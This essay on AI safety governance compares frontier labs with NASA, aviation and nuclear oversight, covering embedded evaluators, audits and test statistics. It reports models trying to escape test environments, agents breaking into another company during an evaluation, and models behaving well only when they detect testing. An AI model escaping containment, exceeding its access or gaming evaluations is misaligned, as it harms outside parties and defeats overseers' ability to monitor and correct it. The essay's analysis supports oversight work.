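Outside evaluators have more time for detail but no authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that developers bring independent evaluators inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and much the same tools as its own risk assessment teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers can't see customer data, privileged legal advice or details of how the models are built. METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks and incidents. Anthropic can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but it can't block publication, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

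This gives METR far better access than it had at OpenAI after the July incident. But METR can't stop a training run or refuse a waiver, so its role is closer to that of NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, which could only advise. It also has few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

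OpenAI has offered less. On November 16 it signed agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman had promised employee-level access.

### Dissent and appeal

An AI company could easily copy NASA's rules for formal dissent. A researcher who thought a training run should stop could take the case to the board, and the company would record both sides' reasons.

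People will use such a rule only if they think it is safe to speak. OpenAI dismissed three researchers around the start of October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, since evaluators need some of the information that a company wants to keep secret.

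Clear rules about what employees may say would help. Anthropic lets its staff talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about the excluded categories. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also makes it hard to report an employee's unproven doubt, such as Roger Boisjoly's doubt about cold O-rings.

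### Outside investigators and auditors

METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's July incident, and METR is now investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behavior. The Columbia board worked similarly, but NASA did not control what the board could see.

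*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an outside review after a serious incident. It also calls for auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, using its records and interviews with staff, because testing models alone can miss risks that come from the organization. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it called the peak of current practice in January 2026, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and METR's access at Anthropic seems to be a step toward it.

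Independent checking is rare in published research too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting models to act as people intend. None cited a replication, an audit or an attack test by outsiders. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28 percent.

In late September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for independent external auditors. The companies still control much of what the auditors see, and may also pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they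 assess.

Anthropic has proposed stricter rules for all developers of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Accenture would apparently not qualify as the independent evaluator. Developers would also have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits and incident reports.

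Compulsory reporting could backfire if companies expect punishment. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, says the worst result would be companies hiding flaws for fear of an automatic shutdown. Aviation partly addresses this problem through international rules under which safety investigations establish what happened and how to prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation recommends this approach for AI in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. But NASA took 20 months to declare a mishap over Starliner, so the decision to start an investigation should probably not belong to the organization that had the accident.

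### One more test before wider use

An AI company can do something like NASA's extra Artemis flight by first testing a model with few tools and no internet access, then giving it more tools and access only after it has done well.

Developers can set out the reasons for taking the next step in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says its outside assessors will complement its own safety cases for models during training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims:

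- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into trying.
- They have not tried during internal use.
- The company would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An outsider can check each of these claims separately. The checks will be most useful if OpenAI waits for the results before it trains or releases a more capable model.

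A test can also be the dangerous step, as it was at OpenAI in July.

### What 10,000 clean runs prove

AI developers can run far more trials than NASA could. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from an isolated test environment in 1.5 percent of test runs. A failure that common has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs. The Shuttle averaged 4.5 flights a year, so it would have needed 44 years to fly 200 times.

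The advantage shrinks when failures are rare, because customers run the model far more often than testers do. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a failure. The same calculation that showed 24 safe Shuttle flights to be weak evidence puts the model's failure rate below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At a million runs a day, there could still be about 300 failures a day.

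| Test runs without a failure | Rules out failure rates above | Failures still possible at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

Aviation engineers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. A developer doing a million test runs a day would need more than eight years to support a one-in-a-billion claim by counting failures alone. Navaie uses the figure only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the accident statistics and stable technology that would make such a target meaningful. Most of the 300 daily failures might also be trivial, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a single evaluation.

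The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Thousands of runs on similar tasks may provide little evidence about an unusual one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), an early attempt to apply both accident theories to AI, describes a related problem with industrial controllers that adjust their own settings. Some ran smoothly for a long time and then began to swing wildly, partly because steady conditions had given them too little information to keep their settings accurate.

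A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, which is one of Robinson's worries in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If a model detects 99 percent of tests and always behaves well during those, only 100 of the 10,000 runs are evidence of how it acts in real use. Those 100 runs can rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a day.

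An AI model may behave better when it is being watched, a problem NASA never had with its O-rings. But some NASA tests did hide a problem. Orion's heat shield didn't crack in tests because they heated it more than a real skip entry would. Both NASA and AI developers need tests that match real conditions more closely, but this is harder with a model that may be checking for the differences. Developers also need evidence from models' ordinary work, which is why Apollo's third claim, about internal use, is so important.

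### Where a model is unlike a spacecraft

Every Shuttle booster had the same weak joint, but NASA launched one Shuttle at a time. An AI developer gives the same model to all its customers at once, so a single flaw can cause trouble in many places on the same day. The developer can repair the model just as quickly by replacing it on its own servers, but it can't replace copies that people have already downloaded. It may also have trouble finding what to repair. Buie-Moltz notes that a faulty car part can usually be identified and replaced, while an AI system's behavior changes with its instructions and surroundings.

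Engineers also had physical theories for seals and heat shields. Thiokol could measure how cold rubber behaves, and NASA's engineers knew which conditions to vary when they tried to reproduce the cracks in Orion's heat shield. AI developers have no agreed theory that predicts what a model will do with an unfamiliar task. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose model safe, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited.

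But developers can run some experiments that NASA could not. They can rerun the same model from the same starting point, compare versions saved at different stages of training, and examine its internal workings, as Goodfire's researchers will do at OpenAI. NASA could not relaunch Challenger on a warmer day to see whether it would survive. Thiokol had data on cold rubber a year before the accident, so a physical theory was not enough to save the crew. AI developers lack such a theory, which is a reason for them to take unexplained results more seriously than NASA did.

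A grounded spacecraft is usually safe, whereas a model can do harm during training. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the July incident, but they soon failed again. 华尔街见闻 reports that an alarm went off but did not shut down the model, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. The contrast with NASA isn't absolute, since the Apollo 1 crew died during a launch-pad rehearsal, and a model that isn't running can't hurt anyone.

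Stopping is easier for an AI developer than for NASA after liftoff. Halting a training run wastes computing time, and the company may lose its lead, but no crew depends on the run to get home. Like calling off a landing on an aircraft carrier, stopping is probably the safe choice for most training runs, so a serious alarm could stop the run automatically, and people could then decide whether to restart it.

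Astronauts consent to the risks they take, but Hugging Face was exposed to risk from AI without being asked. Altman told Politico in October that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to the L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). That trade may be worth making, but he can't accept it on other people's behalf.

NASA's record on consent is weaker than it looks. Challenger's crew had probably heard little about the booster joint, which the chief astronaut called "the secret seal". The law required a White House review before NASA could put the public at risk by launching a plutonium-powered probe, but NASA's staff gave the reviewers a groundless risk estimate of 1 in 100,000. An AI law that required a risk estimate could fail in the same way if developers chose the assumptions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors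 to be able to set their own measures and criteria.

### The case for working like a nuclear plant

Unlike NASA in the Shuttle years, AI companies have close rivals. In his October 2026 article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, an associate professor at the University of Bath, describes them as hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. In his view, the nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself.

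After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies feared that another failure anywhere would destroy public confidence in all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. According to a summary in Roznama Dunya's *مصنوعی ذہانت،ترقی کی دوڑ اور تباہی کا خطرہ* (2026), Bhardwaj wants powerful AI models to be independently tested and peer reviewed before they go into general use.

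The institute's record is a good argument for this. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, calls the institute's inspections "way more intrusive" than the commission's. The institute's inspectors also know what to look for, and David Victor, who sits on its advisory board, warns in L.A. Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that review by people who lack this knowledge can be worse than nothing.

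Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. Hiring such people would cost little, and they could plan for human error without a theory of how models behave. According to Tom's Hardware, he also argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any meltdown, so AI companies should have at least as much redundancy as a power plant.

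But the nuclear plants with this record run familiar designs. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes their safety to systems that took decades to build and included "extensive trial and error", which Robinson says AI companies can no longer risk. Most utilities in 1979 also served their own territories, so a company that shared a safety lesson was not helping a competitor take its customers. Victor concedes that AI companies won't want to lend their best engineers or risk their secrets, and suggests that a separate, well-paid staff could do the reviews. He also thinks companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will step in, and doubts the American government can still make that threat credible.

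New reactor companies are a closer match for AI developers. Many have founders from Silicon Valley, and their designs are novel. According to Futurism, several have avoided requests to join the institute.

### The case that a frontier organization cannot be highly reliable

One could conclude from NASA's history that an organization working at the frontier can't be highly reliable, however well it is run. NASA had skilled engineers, an outside safety panel and two thorough investigations of the Shuttle, yet it used a leaking spacesuit for another spacewalk and launched a crew on a spacecraft whose thrusters it did not understand. Williams and Yampolskiy, following Weick, list limited trial-and-error learning as a trait of high-reliability organizations. A frontier AI developer can hardly have that trait, because it learns what a new model can do mainly by running it.

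If this is right, telling AI companies to work like nuclear plants means telling them to leave the frontier. They should then focus on limiting the harm a failure can do, which may mean building less capable systems or building them more slowly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a distraction, but he also said that if AI experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

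The Shuttle became much safer over its life, so an organization can improve a great deal without qualifying as highly reliable. Boin and Schulman's idea of a reliability-seeking organization allows for this.

But most of that improvement came only after NASA had lost two crews. AI developers can learn the same way from failures like the one in July, which did limited damage, but they could not count on being able to learn after the irreversible loss of control that Robinson fears.
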